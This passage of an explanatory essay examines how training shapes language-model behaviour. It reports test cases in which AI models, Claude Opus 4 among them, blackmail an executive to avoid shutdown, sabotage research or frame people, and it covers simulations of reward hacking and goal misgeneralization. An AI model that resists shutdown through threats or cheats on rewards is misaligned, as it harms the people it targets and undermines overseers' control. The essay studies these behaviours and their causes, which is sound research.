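| A wrong answer that the original model gave most often | 24.1 points |
| A coin toss | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 points |

Replacing correct rewards with coin tosses reduced the 29.1-point gain by only 7.7 points. But the coin tosses did little for other families of models. OLMo2-7B improved significantly only with correct rewards, and Llama models mostly stayed level or got worse when the rewards were random or wrong. Since the questions, algorithm and reward rules were the same, the difference must come from how the models already differed, most plausibly because of their pretraining.

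Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to the Qwen model's habit of writing a short Python program and then making up the output, since it couldn't run the program. The model did this in 65% of its answers, and was right in 60.9% of those and 28.0% of the others. Rewarding answers by coin toss eventually raised the share containing code to 95.6%. With rewards for correct answers, the share rose at first and then fell as the model got better at solving problems in words, which suggests that these rewards did more than amplify the habit.

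The model might have used code on easier problems. To check, the researchers forced every answer to begin with a sentence announcing the use of Python. This raised the score by 15 points, to 64.4%, without any training. The same opening lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%, so writing code helps only a model that is good at it. In a further test, they withheld rewards from answers containing the word "python". The format reward then stopped working, but the reward for wrong answers still produced its full gain on MATH-500, so code was evidently not the only useful habit that training could bring out.

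### How a coin toss can favour a habit

The algorithm in these experiments, GRPO, has the model write a group of answers to each question. It gives each answer an *advantage*, *A*, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training raises the probability of an answer's tokens if *A* is positive and lowers it if *A* is negative. When coin tosses decide the rewards, *A* is zero on average, so these changes should cancel out.

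They don't quite cancel, because GRPO also limits how far each round of training can move the model. Let ρ be a token's new probability divided by its probability at the start of the round. For each token, GRPO tries to increase

min(ρ*A*, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)*A*)

where "clip" replaces any ρ outside the limits with the nearest limit. Suppose ε is 0.2. Once ρ is above 1.2, upward pushes stop having an effect but downward pushes continue. Below 0.8, only upward pushes have an effect.

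If a token starts with a probability of 1%, its clipping limits are 0.8% and 1.2%, and training can push it back if it crosses either one. For a token that starts at 90%, the upper limit would be 108%, which it can never reach. If it falls below its lower limit of 72%, only updates that raise its probability take effect. Clipping therefore tends to protect and strengthen whatever the model already does often.

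When Shao and colleagues disabled clipping, rewards assigned by coin toss no longer gave a robust improvement, although some runs still improved by chance. In a February 2026 revision of their paper, they attribute such gains to clipping and say they do not reflect genuine improvements in capability. On this account, the model acquired the habit in pretraining and the algorithm amplified it, while the reward contributed no information.

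*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the mechanism, arguing that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's answers are. It instead proposes that random rewards do less damage to an accurate model because such a model writes fewer wrong answers that could earn a reward by luck.

### Contamination and weak baselines

A more basic worry is that Qwen's pretraining text may have contained the test questions and their answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results in reinforcement learning to this contamination. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that random rewards switch the model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers, and identifies the network layers involved. But it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which could also happen if the model had switched to a better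 method.

Shao and colleagues report some of the evidence for contamination. On the 2024 questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition, random rewards raised the Qwen model's score by 10.2 points and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On the 2025 questions, written after the model's knowledge cutoff, correct rewards did clearly better than the other reward rules, which changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Contamination would explain the difference, although each year has only 30 questions, so one question is worth more than three points. However, the model stayed accurate when the numbers in familiar problems were changed, which it could not have done by reciting stored answers.

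Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raised a different objection, with *Spurious Rewards* as their first example. They argue that if reinforcement learning improves reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the original model when the original gets a few worked examples in its prompt, which requires no training. A poor prompt lowers the original model's score and makes any gain from training look larger.

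The follow-up post *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* shows how serious this problem can be. An irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4 points over the default prompt, nearly as much as training with rewards decided by coin toss did. Shao and colleagues reply that their findings hold across prompts. Either way, the objection supports the view that reward strengthens existing abilities, because a prompt can't bring out an ability the model lacks.

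### Giving the original model more attempts

A model that solves a problem once in fifty attempts will usually look incapable of solving it if it gets only one. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, therefore compared models by *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. To reduce noise, they collected *n* answers to each problem, where *n* is at least *k*, counted the *c* correct ones, and calculated

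pass@*k* = average over problems of [1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)]

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers from *n*. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct answer. With four answers, one of them correct, three of the six possible pairs do not include the correct one, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, over the course of training with GRPO and correct rewards. The new problems come from the same collection as the training problems.

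| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training made the model much better with one attempt and slightly worse with 256. To see how this can happen, suppose a model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. Its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@256 is almost 100%. If training raises one problem to 90% and lowers the other to zero, pass@1 rises to 45% and pass@256 falls to 50%.

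Yue and colleagues found much the same in programming and in problems that include pictures, and six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. Of the 30 AIME problems from 2024, the original model solved 23 and a trained version solved 19, all of which the original also solved. There were small exceptions, such as MATH-500, where the model trained for 150 steps still led the original at 256 attempts, by 97.2% to 96.2%.

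With hundreds of attempts, a model might get some answers right by luck. The researchers therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The original model had found at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 problems. They conclude that the original model limits what the trained model can do. Raising a success rate from 10% to 28% still helps users, because one correct answer among 256 attempts is of little use to someone who can't recognise it.

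Supervised fine-tuning gave a different result. A model fine-tuned on answers from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, outperformed the original model at every number of attempts tested. Yue and colleagues infer that example answers can add reasoning patterns that reward doesn't. But DeepSeek-R1's developers had trained it with reinforcement learning, so some of what the fine-tuned model learned from those answers may have come from reward.

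Reward can also remove abilities. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) describe training runs in which accuracy improved for a while and then suddenly collapsed. This happened with two model families and five training recipes. Tests with different prompts showed that methods the model had once used were becoming inaccessible. Huang, Xu and Li reduced the problem by prompting for several methods on each question during training and preventing any one method from dominating.

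### Longer training and known pretraining data

Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would change their result. *ProRL*, a 2025 paper from Nvidia, claims that it would, because prolonged reinforcement learning on varied tasks lets a model solve problems that the original model failed on every attempt. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar claim for training with a curriculum, a planned sequence of tasks.

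Both sides could be right about their own experiments. Suppose a hard problem requires two unusual steps, and the original model takes each one once in a thousand attempts. It will take both about once in a million attempts, so 256 attempts will almost certainly fail. If training on easier problems rewards each step separately until the model takes it half the time, the model will then take both a quarter of the time. Training has strengthened two steps the model already took, and the result is a solution the original model would almost never have found.

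To test such explanations, researchers need to know what a model learned before reinforcement learning. In December 2025 Charlie Zhang and colleagues used artificial reasoning problems so that they could control pretraining, midtraining and reinforcement learning. They reported that reinforcement learning extended what a model could do in 128 attempts only if pretraining had left room for improvement and the training problems were at the edge of the model's ability.

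In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied the same reinforcement learning to successive public checkpoints of OLMo-2, a seven-billion-parameter model, with either correct or random rewards. They tested each resulting model on newly generated arithmetic problems. After 34 billion tokens of pretraining, neither reward raised accuracy by more than about half a percentage point on average. At the end of pretraining, after 3,896 billion tokens, correct rewards raised accuracy by 79.5 points from an initial 2.5%, while random rewards raised it by only 4.3 points.

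Midtraining then introduced selected high-quality and task-focused text. After the first five billion tokens, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points from a start of 13.5%. Luck played a large part, as only four of the eight runs reached between 59% and 77.5%. The effect was also unstable across twelve midtraining checkpoints, with the average change ranging from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeding 10 at only three.

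Memorised test answers can't easily explain these gains on fresh problems. Mao and colleagues also tested the idea that random rewards merely do less damage to accurate models. They saved answers written by two checkpoints, attached random rewards to them, and trained both checkpoints on each set of answers. The table gives the average gain over 16 runs.

| Who wrote the answers | Gain of the checkpoint from the end of pretraining | Gain of the checkpoint from early midtraining |
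|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |
| Early midtraining | 2.9 points | 13.7 points |

Within each row, both checkpoints learned from the same answers and rewards, so the number of wrong answers rewarded by luck cannot explain why one gained more. Something about the later checkpoint made it respond better. The new text in midtraining is an obvious candidate, but confirming this would require repeating midtraining without that text.

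The instruction in the prompt mattered too. When the researchers replaced each question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, some runs with random rewards still raised accuracy from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Neither the rewards nor the questions contained any mathematics to learn from, so the successful runs must have drawn on what the model already knew.

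### Competition between motives

Reward might strengthen motives as well as mathematical skill. The behavioural selection model, proposed by researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes how this could happen. In this model, several patterns of thought compete to influence what an AI system does, and a pattern gains influence when the actions it leads to earn rewards. This is the same logic as the covariance formula for traits. But a wish to help the user and a wish for a high score may lead to the same program in a coding task, and rewarding that program cannot favour one wish over the other.

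Geodesic, an AI safety research group, published simple simulations in 2026 of what happens in such a tie. Each possible behaviour has a score, and a higher score makes it more probable. If *pᵢ* is the probability of behaviour *i* and *rᵢ* its reward, training changes its score in proportion to

*pᵢ*(*rᵢ* − average reward)

A behaviour that is common at the start gets more reinforcement than a rarer one that earns the same reward. Suppose two behaviours earn the same reward and make up 6% and 4% of a model's answers, while the rest earn nothing. By the time 99% of answers earn a reward, the first behaviour makes up about 92% of the rewarded answers, up from 60% at the start.

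This effect depends on the learning rule. Under the simpler rule used earlier to connect reward with the covariance formula, each behaviour's probability grows according to its reward alone, and the split would stay at 60 to 40. Geodesic acknowledges that its results may not hold for other ways of representing the probabilities.

The outcome changes when the rewards differ. In another simulation, honest work earns an average reward of 0.8, because the model can't solve every task, while cheating always earns 1. If cheating is rare enough at the start, the model first learns to work honestly, but with enough further training it switches to cheating. When Geodesic simulated training on small samples of answers, some runs that began in a favourable state learned to cheat because, by chance, they tried it early.

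In a third simulation, two motives produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. The training curves are identical whichever motive is more common at the start, so an engineer watching them would see no warning. Geodesic offers these simulations as aids to intuition and says they don't prove that language models behave this way.

### When a behaviour is rare enough to count as absent

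The two learning rules also have different effects on a rare behaviour that earns more reward than a common one. Suppose these are the only two behaviours, the rare one's reward is higher by 0.2, and the learning rate is 0.1. The table gives the approximate number of steps before the rare behaviour makes up half of all answers.

| Starting probability | If growth depends on reward alone | If growth also depends on frequency |
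|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 345 | 25,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 690 | 25 million |

Making the behaviour a thousand times rarer only doubles the wait under the first rule, but makes the wait a thousand times longer under the second, which in practice is little different from the behaviour being absent. Real language models are more complicated than either rule, because rewarding one answer also makes similar answers more likely.

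Reward can also act only on answers the model writes, a limit that both calculations leave out. In the training run that Yue and colleagues followed for 450 steps, the model answered each of 128 problems eight times per step, or about 460,000 answers in total. A behaviour with a probability of one in ten thousand per answer would appear about 46 times, often enough for reward to strengthen it. At one in a billion, it would have only about one chance in 2,000 of appearing during the run.

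Yet 256 attempts would have only a 2.5% chance of revealing the one-in-ten-thousand behaviour. So even if a trained model solves a problem that its original failed 256 times, the reward may have strengthened a solution that was already there. Raising *k* without limit doesn't help, because, as Yue and colleagues point out, choosing tokens at random would eventually produce any solution. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a particular solution of 100 tokens would turn up once in 10⁵⁰⁰ attempts, which is far too rare to count as already present. A behaviour has to occur often enough to turn up in a given amount of training before it counts as present.

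### An experiment that would decide

Researchers could settle much of this by planting a problem-solving method in pretraining text at known frequencies, such as one document in a hundred, one in ten thousand, one in a million, or none. They would pretrain several models on each version of the text, then train some copies of each model with correct rewards and others with random rewards, for both short and long periods, and leave some copies without reinforcement learning. The published version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends random rewards as a control in such work. The original models should get as many attempts at the test problems as the trained ones had during training, so that researchers don't mistake a rare ability for a missing one.

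If correct rewards produced the method nearly as often in models that had never seen it as in models that had, that would be good evidence that reward can create a behaviour. If success fell steadily with the method's frequency in the pretraining text and disappeared when the method was absent, reward would mainly be strengthening what pretraining supplied. Researchers would also need versions of the text without the method's component steps, much as Misra and Mahowald deleted related constructions from their training text. Otherwise, they could mistake a new combination of familiar steps for an entirely new method.

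Geodesic suggests an experiment on habits that would take fewer resources. Researchers would fine-tune copies of a model to show a trait that has no effect on reward, such as calling software bugs goblins, each in a different proportion of its answers. They would then give every copy the same reinforcement learning and measure how often it still showed the trait. If the gap widened between copies that started with more goblins and those that started with fewer, the result would favour the rule in which common behaviours get more reinforcement, whereas if the proportions hardly changed, it would favour the simpler rule.

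## Blackmail in safety tests: one behaviour, two explanations

Geodesic's proposed experiment would start from a habit that researchers had planted. Developers usually have to start from a finished model that does something alarming and work back to the cause. In May and June 2026 Anthropic and Google DeepMind each published an explanation of why their models sometimes resort to blackmail in tests. Anthropic attributed the behaviour mainly to internet text in the pretraining data, and Google DeepMind to the model that had written the fine-tuning answers.

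### The test

Lakshana Palat's *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* describes the test Anthropic ran in 2025. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 access to the e-mail of a fictional company, Summit Bridge, and told it to weigh the long-term consequences of its actions. The e-mails showed that the company was about to shut the model down, and that Kyle Johnson, the executive responsible, was having an affair. Claude could accept the decision, object to it, or threaten to expose Johnson. In some versions of the test it chose blackmail up to 96% of the time.

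Anthropic's later experiments start from lower figures because they use different models and different mixtures of tests. One starts from a blackmail rate of 65%, and another from an average of 22% across three tests in which a model can blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. A fall within one experiment is therefore informative, but a difference between experiments may only reflect the different models and tests.

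Anthropic's original report, which *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces in part, found some willingness to do this kind of harm in models from every major provider it tested, not only in Claude. The company knew of no such case outside experiments. A tendency shared by so many models suggests a common cause, which could be their training data, since all these companies train on much the same internet text. But the cause could also be the test scenario, which was the same for all the models and made blackmail an obvious move.

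### Anthropic's explanation

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three possible causes in *Teaching Claude Why*. The training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless might have rewarded bad conduct by accident. Training in other skills might have produced blackmail as a side effect. Or the safety training might have left a gap, so that in unfamiliar situations Claude fell back on what pretraining had taught it about how AIs behave in stories. They concluded the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations, whereas the test gives a model tools and lets it act alone.

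In a thread on X, Anthropic named a more specific cause, "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The researchers were more cautious in their own report, saying only that the model most likely learned its expectations of AIs from science fiction.

In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had another name than when it was called Claude. This fits the idea that safety training had shaped a character called Claude and that other names brought out an older pattern of behaviour. However, the rate of misbehaviour was still high under the name Claude.

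Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same research, describes a second test in which the company put a smaller model through a reduced version of its safety training. Misconduct fell slightly and then levelled off. If the rewards had been encouraging misconduct, the rate should have risen.

The researchers also tried to change what the model expected of AIs. They took a model that had only been through pretraining, trained it on 14 million tokens of fiction about AIs that behave well, and then fine-tuned it on ordinary conversations. It misbehaved significantly less than a model trained without the stories, although none of the stories was intended to be about blackmail. With a much larger collection, which added documents about Claude's *constitution* (Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and act), the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Models that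 started reinforcement learning with this advantage kept it throughout.

This is good evidence that text can influence the behaviour, but the case against the other two causes is incomplete. The reinforcement learning in these experiments used tasks that targeted harmlessness, and the reduced safety training concentrated on the same kind of data. Claude 4's full training also rewarded other skills, and an experiment that leaves out those rewards cannot rule out that they contributed to the blackmail.

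### What reduced the blackmail

Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on scenarios very like the test. They had the model respond to thousands of these scenarios and kept about 10,000 responses in which it resisted the temptation to misbehave. Training on these responses lowered the average rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%.

They then regenerated the responses with an added instruction to take ethics and established rules seriously, and deleted the instruction before training. The model resisted temptation in both sets of examples, but in the new set it also discussed why. Training on the new set brought the rate down to about 3%, and a larger set of the same kind brought it to about 1%.

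A quite different dataset did just as well with about 1/28 as much text. In this one, a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. A Claude model rewrote each answer to agree more closely with the constitution, and this step mattered most. Without it, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

According to Anthropic, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail test. But the company trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the test, and Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in less similar situations far more often than Opus 4.5 did. Later models may also have seen descriptions of the test in their pretraining text. The researchers avoided this risk in their own experiments by using models that predated the test's publication. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four other failures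 in frontier models acting as agents, including sabotaged code and help with fraud.

### Evil machines or disgruntled employees?

Anthropic's sentence about the internet got far more attention than the experiments. Marginal Revolution's *Self-fulfilling misalignment?* (2026) connected it with researcher Alex Turner's suggestion that writing about dangerous AI could help produce such AI. Futurism's *Blame Game* accused the company of blaming humanity.

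Simon Lermen made the most detailed objection in *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition*, a post on the forum LessWrong. *Hyperstition* here means the idea that text about misaligned AI causes misaligned AI. Lermen accepts that pretraining influences how models behave, but he doubts that Anthropic has shown which text is responsible. He offers two other explanations that fit the same results.

- The model may have drawn on stories about people. Pretraining text has plenty of blackmail between humans, and the scenario practically asks for it, since the affair has no purpose in the plot except as leverage. Claude may have cast itself as an employee about to lose a job.
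- Reinforcement learning may have given the model a weak drive towards power, and its general knowledge may have told it that blackmail would serve.

In either case, many stories about admirable AIs could have overwhelmed the tendency even if they were unrelated to its cause. Lermen also points out that Anthropic's most effective remedy was practice in ethical reasoning, not fiction about AI.

One commenter replied that this last point confuses the remedy with the cause. Extra training can overpower a tendency from pretraining, so its success is little evidence of where the tendency came from. That is right, but for the same reason, the success of the good stories is little evidence that bad stories caused the behaviour. The results do show that a change to the model's picture of AIs can survive ordinary fine-tuning and alter its conduct, which makes Anthropic's account plausible. Testing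 that account further would require removing the suspect text and training the model again.

### Varying the amount of text about AI

*Alignment Pretraining*, by Cameron Tice and colleagues, did this with models of 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers trained four versions on about 550 billion tokens each. The first used ordinary web text. For the second, they filtered out most discussion of AI, along with hostile fictional machines such as HAL 9000. This removed 9.3% of the main pretraining text, which they replaced with repeats of other documents. The other two used the ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs facing serious decisions behaved badly in one version and well in the other.

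The researchers then described thousands of situations to each model and asked which of two actions, one acceptable and one harmful, an AI assistant would take. The artificial documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 tested whether any effect extended to situations the documents did not cover. The table gives the share of harmful choices.

| Pretraining text | Situations the documents covered | Other situations |
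|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI lowered the rate by 14 to 18 points, which is the most direct evidence for Anthropic's claim. But the filter also removed neutral and favourable discussion of AI, so the drop can't be attributed to text about evil machines alone. Adding text about badly behaved AIs is a better way to isolate that text's effect, and it raised the rate by six points in the situations the text covered but not in others.

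A model that guessed between the two options would choose the harmful one half the time, so the starting rate of 45% may reflect guessing by a small model more than a tendency towards harm. If so, the good documents taught the model an answer it had lacked.

The effects changed again after Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same fine-tuning and preference training. When a prompt asked for helpful, honest and harmless conduct, the ordinary model chose harm 34% of the time and the model trained on extra documents about good AIs did so 9% of the time. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra documents about bad AIs now did better than the ordinary one. They suggest that early exposure to bad conduct may make it easier for later training to target. When they instead added the documents about bad AIs near the end of pretraining, they did produce a lasting increase in harmful choices.

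Each version was trained only once, and the models were too weak to take the e-mail test. A team member, commenting on Lermen's post, called the benefit of filtering modest and said that adding good examples had worked far better. The study makes it likely that writing about AI affects how models act, but it does not show that such writing caused Claude to blackmail.

### Gemini before and after reinforcement learning

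For *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team took the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash and gave them only supervised fine-tuning. It then compared them with the released versions, which had also gone through the later stages of training. The tests covered ethical dilemmas, refusals, cheating on programming tasks and 50,000 anonymised user prompts.

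The two versions of each model behaved very similarly. The team concluded that pretraining and SFT together account for most of Gemini's safety-relevant behaviour, and warned against assuming the same of other companies' models. Readers of Google DeepMind's post fairly objected that the comparison does not separate pretraining from SFT, and that it may only show that Google's reinforcement learning for safety was weak.

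It also doesn't rule out feedback as an earlier influence. Rewards given to a previous model may have shaped Gemini's example answers, as probably happened with GPT-5.5's goblins.

### Swapping the teacher

In June the team looked more closely at where three of Gemini's traits came from: blackmail in a modified version of Anthropic's test, *date confusion* (doubting that the year is 2026), and distress when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* introduces *post-training diffing*, a method that starts with two training procedures, one that produces the trait and one that does not, and swaps parts between them until the trait appears or disappears.

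The procedure that did not produce the trait was the one used to train Olmo 3, Ai2's open model. The team picked 10,000 prompts at random from Olmo's fine-tuning data and used them to train the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash. One run used the answers in Olmo's published data, which QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 had written. Another used Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to the same prompts. Gemini 3 Flash resorted to blackmail after training on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers but not after training on the answers from Olmo's data.

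The starting model and the prompts were the same, so the difference in behaviour came from the answers. Pretraining had not fixed the behaviour, and it could arise without Google's own choice of prompts. Students trained on answers from two other teachers, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, also did not pick up the Gemini trait. In general, students of more blackmail-prone teachers were more prone to blackmail themselves, although their rates did not closely match, since students blackmailed more than their teachers did. Date confusion also depended on the teacher, but distress fell when the team replaced Google's prompts with Olmo's, regardless of which model wrote the answers.

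A weak model might not blackmail anyone because it doesn't recognise the opportunity, which is probably why Olmo doesn't. The Gemini model trained on Olmo's answers recognised the opportunity slightly less often than the others, but when it did, it was the least likely to act on it. Lost ability therefore doesn't fully explain its better conduct.

Next, to find which answers mattered, the team exchanged or removed only the answers to the 540 prompts, out of 10,000, in which Gemini or the Olmo teacher had played a role.

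| Answers to the 540 role-play prompts | Answers to the other 9,460 | Blackmail after training? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Gemini's | Yes |
| Olmo's | Olmo's | No |
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Yes |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | No |
| None (prompts left out) | Gemini's | Yes |

The table simplifies results that were measured as rates, and blackmail was the noisiest measure. Still, the fourth and fifth rows differ only in how Gemini's role-play, about 5% of the examples, was handled. Replacing it with another teacher's role-play removed the blackmail, while deleting it had almost no effect.

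The team thinks Gemini blackmails because it readily plays roles, and that a student that learns to do the same will blackmail too. But role-play was not the only influence, because most of the swaps affected blackmail, including one that used Gemini's answers for only 89 prompts involving refusals, less than 1% of the data.

### Why leaving examples out did not work

The result resembles the two assassins. Gemini's role-play answers were enough to produce blackmail when everything else came from Olmo, and Gemini's other answers were enough without them, so blackmail still occurs when only one set is removed. Olmo's role-play answers also show the model another way to behave, so the fourth row, like Goodfire's test with swapped preference labels, partly measures how well the replacement prevents the behaviour.

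Methods that score single examples would struggle here, as they would with the ten web pages that all stated the same fact.

Google DeepMind had listed seven reasons why filtering might fail. Its experiments count against some of them as explanations of the blackmail.

| Possible reason | What the experiments suggest |
|---|---|
| The filter misses mild examples, and the model generalises from them | Still possible |
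| Apparently unrelated answers carry the trait, as in subliminal learning | Less likely, because teacher and student had different starting parameters |
| Fine-tuning tells the model it is Gemini, and it imitates what pretraining text says about Gemini | Unlikely in a simple form, because the three traits behaved differently |
| The answers that remain still suit the kind of assistant that would blackmail | Still possible, with mild support |
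| The prompts leave such situations uncovered, so the model falls back on pretraining | Not the main difference, because new answers to the same prompts were enough |
| Certain prompts push the model towards the trait, whatever the answers | Not the main difference, for the same reason |
| Pretraining fixes the trait permanently | No, because other teachers' answers removed it |

The case against subliminal learning is weaker than it looks, because Tang and colleagues found some transfer between models with different starting parameters. The two remaining explanations are also hard to distinguish. A slightly melodramatic answer could be a mild example of the trait, or a clue to the sort of character who has it.

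### Origin, transmission and remedy

Blackmail raises three questions that can have different answers: where the behaviour first came from, what carried it into this particular model, and what removes it. Similarly, a person can catch an illness from a colleague who brought it back from abroad, and recover with a drug unrelated to either the colleague or the journey. Much of the apparent conflict between the two laboratories disappears once their answers are sorted by question.

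Anthropic's sentence about the internet is about where the trait first came from. Google DeepMind's experiment doesn't show how Gemini 3.1 Pro came to have it, so both companies could be right. Gemini 3.1 Pro may have learned the trait from a previous teacher, but the first teacher must have got it some other way, perhaps from stories about evil machines, stories about people, or a reward.

The two explanations come closer to conflicting over how the tendency reaches the finished model. On Anthropic's account, Claude's pretrained tendency showed through because its later training didn't cover situations like the test. But Gemini stopped blackmailing after training on Olmo's answers, though nothing suggests that those answers dealt with an AI facing shutdown. If a gap in training were enough for the tendency to show, Gemini should have continued. So for Gemini, at least, whether the tendency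 shows depends on which model wrote the fine-tuning answers, even when they are about something else.

The same could be true of Claude without Anthropic having noticed. In the experiments with stories and constitution documents, Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned every model on ordinary conversations from Anthropic's reinforcement learning. A Claude model had presumably written the answers, and they never changed which model wrote them. If learning Claude's style of answering makes a model more willing to blackmail, as learning Gemini's seems to, the effect would have been present in all the models they compared, including the one that started at 65%.

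The findings agree fairly well that new training material helps more than filtering existing material. Anthropic got a small improvement by selecting a model's own good responses, and Google DeepMind similarly found that filtering a teacher's answers leaves the trait in place. Both got larger improvements from different answers, in one case Olmo's and in the other Claude's after an instruction or a rewrite had changed its reasoning. Tice and colleagues also got a larger improvement from adding good examples than from removing discussion of AI. Model Spec Midtraining reduced harmful choices in a similar e-mail test by adding documents.

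### Following the behaviour through two generations

To settle both the origin of the behaviour and its transmission, researchers would have to vary the teacher's training data as well as the student's. They could pretrain one model on ordinary text, a second on text without hostile AIs, and a third on text without people blackmailing each other, replacing whatever they removed with unrelated material of the same length. After the same basic fine-tuning, each model would answer the same 10,000 prompts. The researchers would then train fresh copies of each pretrained model on each set of answers, producing nine kinds of student, and give them all the blackmail test.

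If the student's blackmail rate depended on its own pretraining, regardless of its teacher, Anthropic's account of a gap would look right. If the rate depended on the teacher, Google DeepMind's finding would hold more generally, and the teachers' own rates would indicate where the behaviour came from. A lower rate only in teachers whose training texts contained no hostile AIs would support Anthropic's sentence about the internet, while a lower rate only in those whose texts contained no human blackmailers would support Lermen's first alternative. If all three teachers blackmailed equally often, the cause would probably be the scenario itself or something the texts still had in common.

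The models would have to be capable enough to notice the opportunity, which Olmo 3 hardly ever did after its fine-tuning. The full experiment would therefore take a lot of computing time, since each of Tice and colleagues' much simpler models took about 20,000 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

Two tests that need less training would help narrow down the cause. Anthropic could fine-tune a pretrained Claude on another company's answers to Anthropic's usual prompts. A sharp fall in blackmail would mean that Anthropic's own answers had been contributing to it. Anthropic could also run the blackmail test on checkpoints of Claude Opus 4 from before and after the full course of reinforcement learning, if it has kept them. This would need no new training, and a large rise in blackmail between the two would be a reason to reconsider the explanation that Anthropic considered first and then dropped.

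## What can be learned by varying the inputs of a finished system?

Only Anthropic can retrain Claude or test its unreleased checkpoints. A journalist, regulator or academic usually has access only to the finished product. They can test it by choosing its inputs and recording its outputs, which is called an *audit*. An audit can show what triggers a behaviour and rule out some ideas about what a system has learned, but by itself it rarely shows where the behaviour came from.

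### Comparisons within and between machines

Rahwan and colleagues describe two approaches to studying individual machines. A *within-machine* comparison puts one machine in several conditions, and a *between-machine* comparison puts several machines in the same condition. To study rudeness, for example, an auditor could send one chatbot both polite and hostile questions, or send the same hostile question to five companies' chatbots.

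If *D*, *A*, *F*, *s* and *x* again stand for the data, algorithm, feedback, seed and input, the two comparisons measure

within: *f*(*D*, *A*, *F*, *s*, *x*) − *f*(*D*, *A*, *F*, *s*, *x′*)

between: *f*(*D*₁, *A*₁, *F*₁, *s*₁, *x*) − *f*(*D*₂, *A*₂, *F*₂, *s*₂, *x*)

If one machine reliably responds differently to two inputs, the difference must come from the inputs, because the training is the same. Comparing two machines on the same input shows only that a difference comes from the machines, and any part of their training could be responsible. An outsider may also control only part of the input *x*, because the company can add hidden instructions to every prompt, as OpenAI did for its Nerdy personality.

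Anthropic made both kinds of comparison in its tests of misconduct. It tested models from several providers, and it changed the AI's name in a scenario for Claude Sonnet 4. Changing the name clearly affected the behaviour, but Anthropic could not confirm from this that safety training was the reason.

A chatbot's answers are partly random, so an auditor has to repeat each condition many times. Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer 6% of the time to one wording of a question and 10% of the time to another. The auditor needs about 720 answers to each wording to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level.

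### The agent that ran past the coin

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to dodge enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an agent to play it. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. It trained on 100,000 levels with different layouts, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

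The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its training rewarded. This within-machine comparison rules out the idea that the agent had learned to seek the coin wherever it was.

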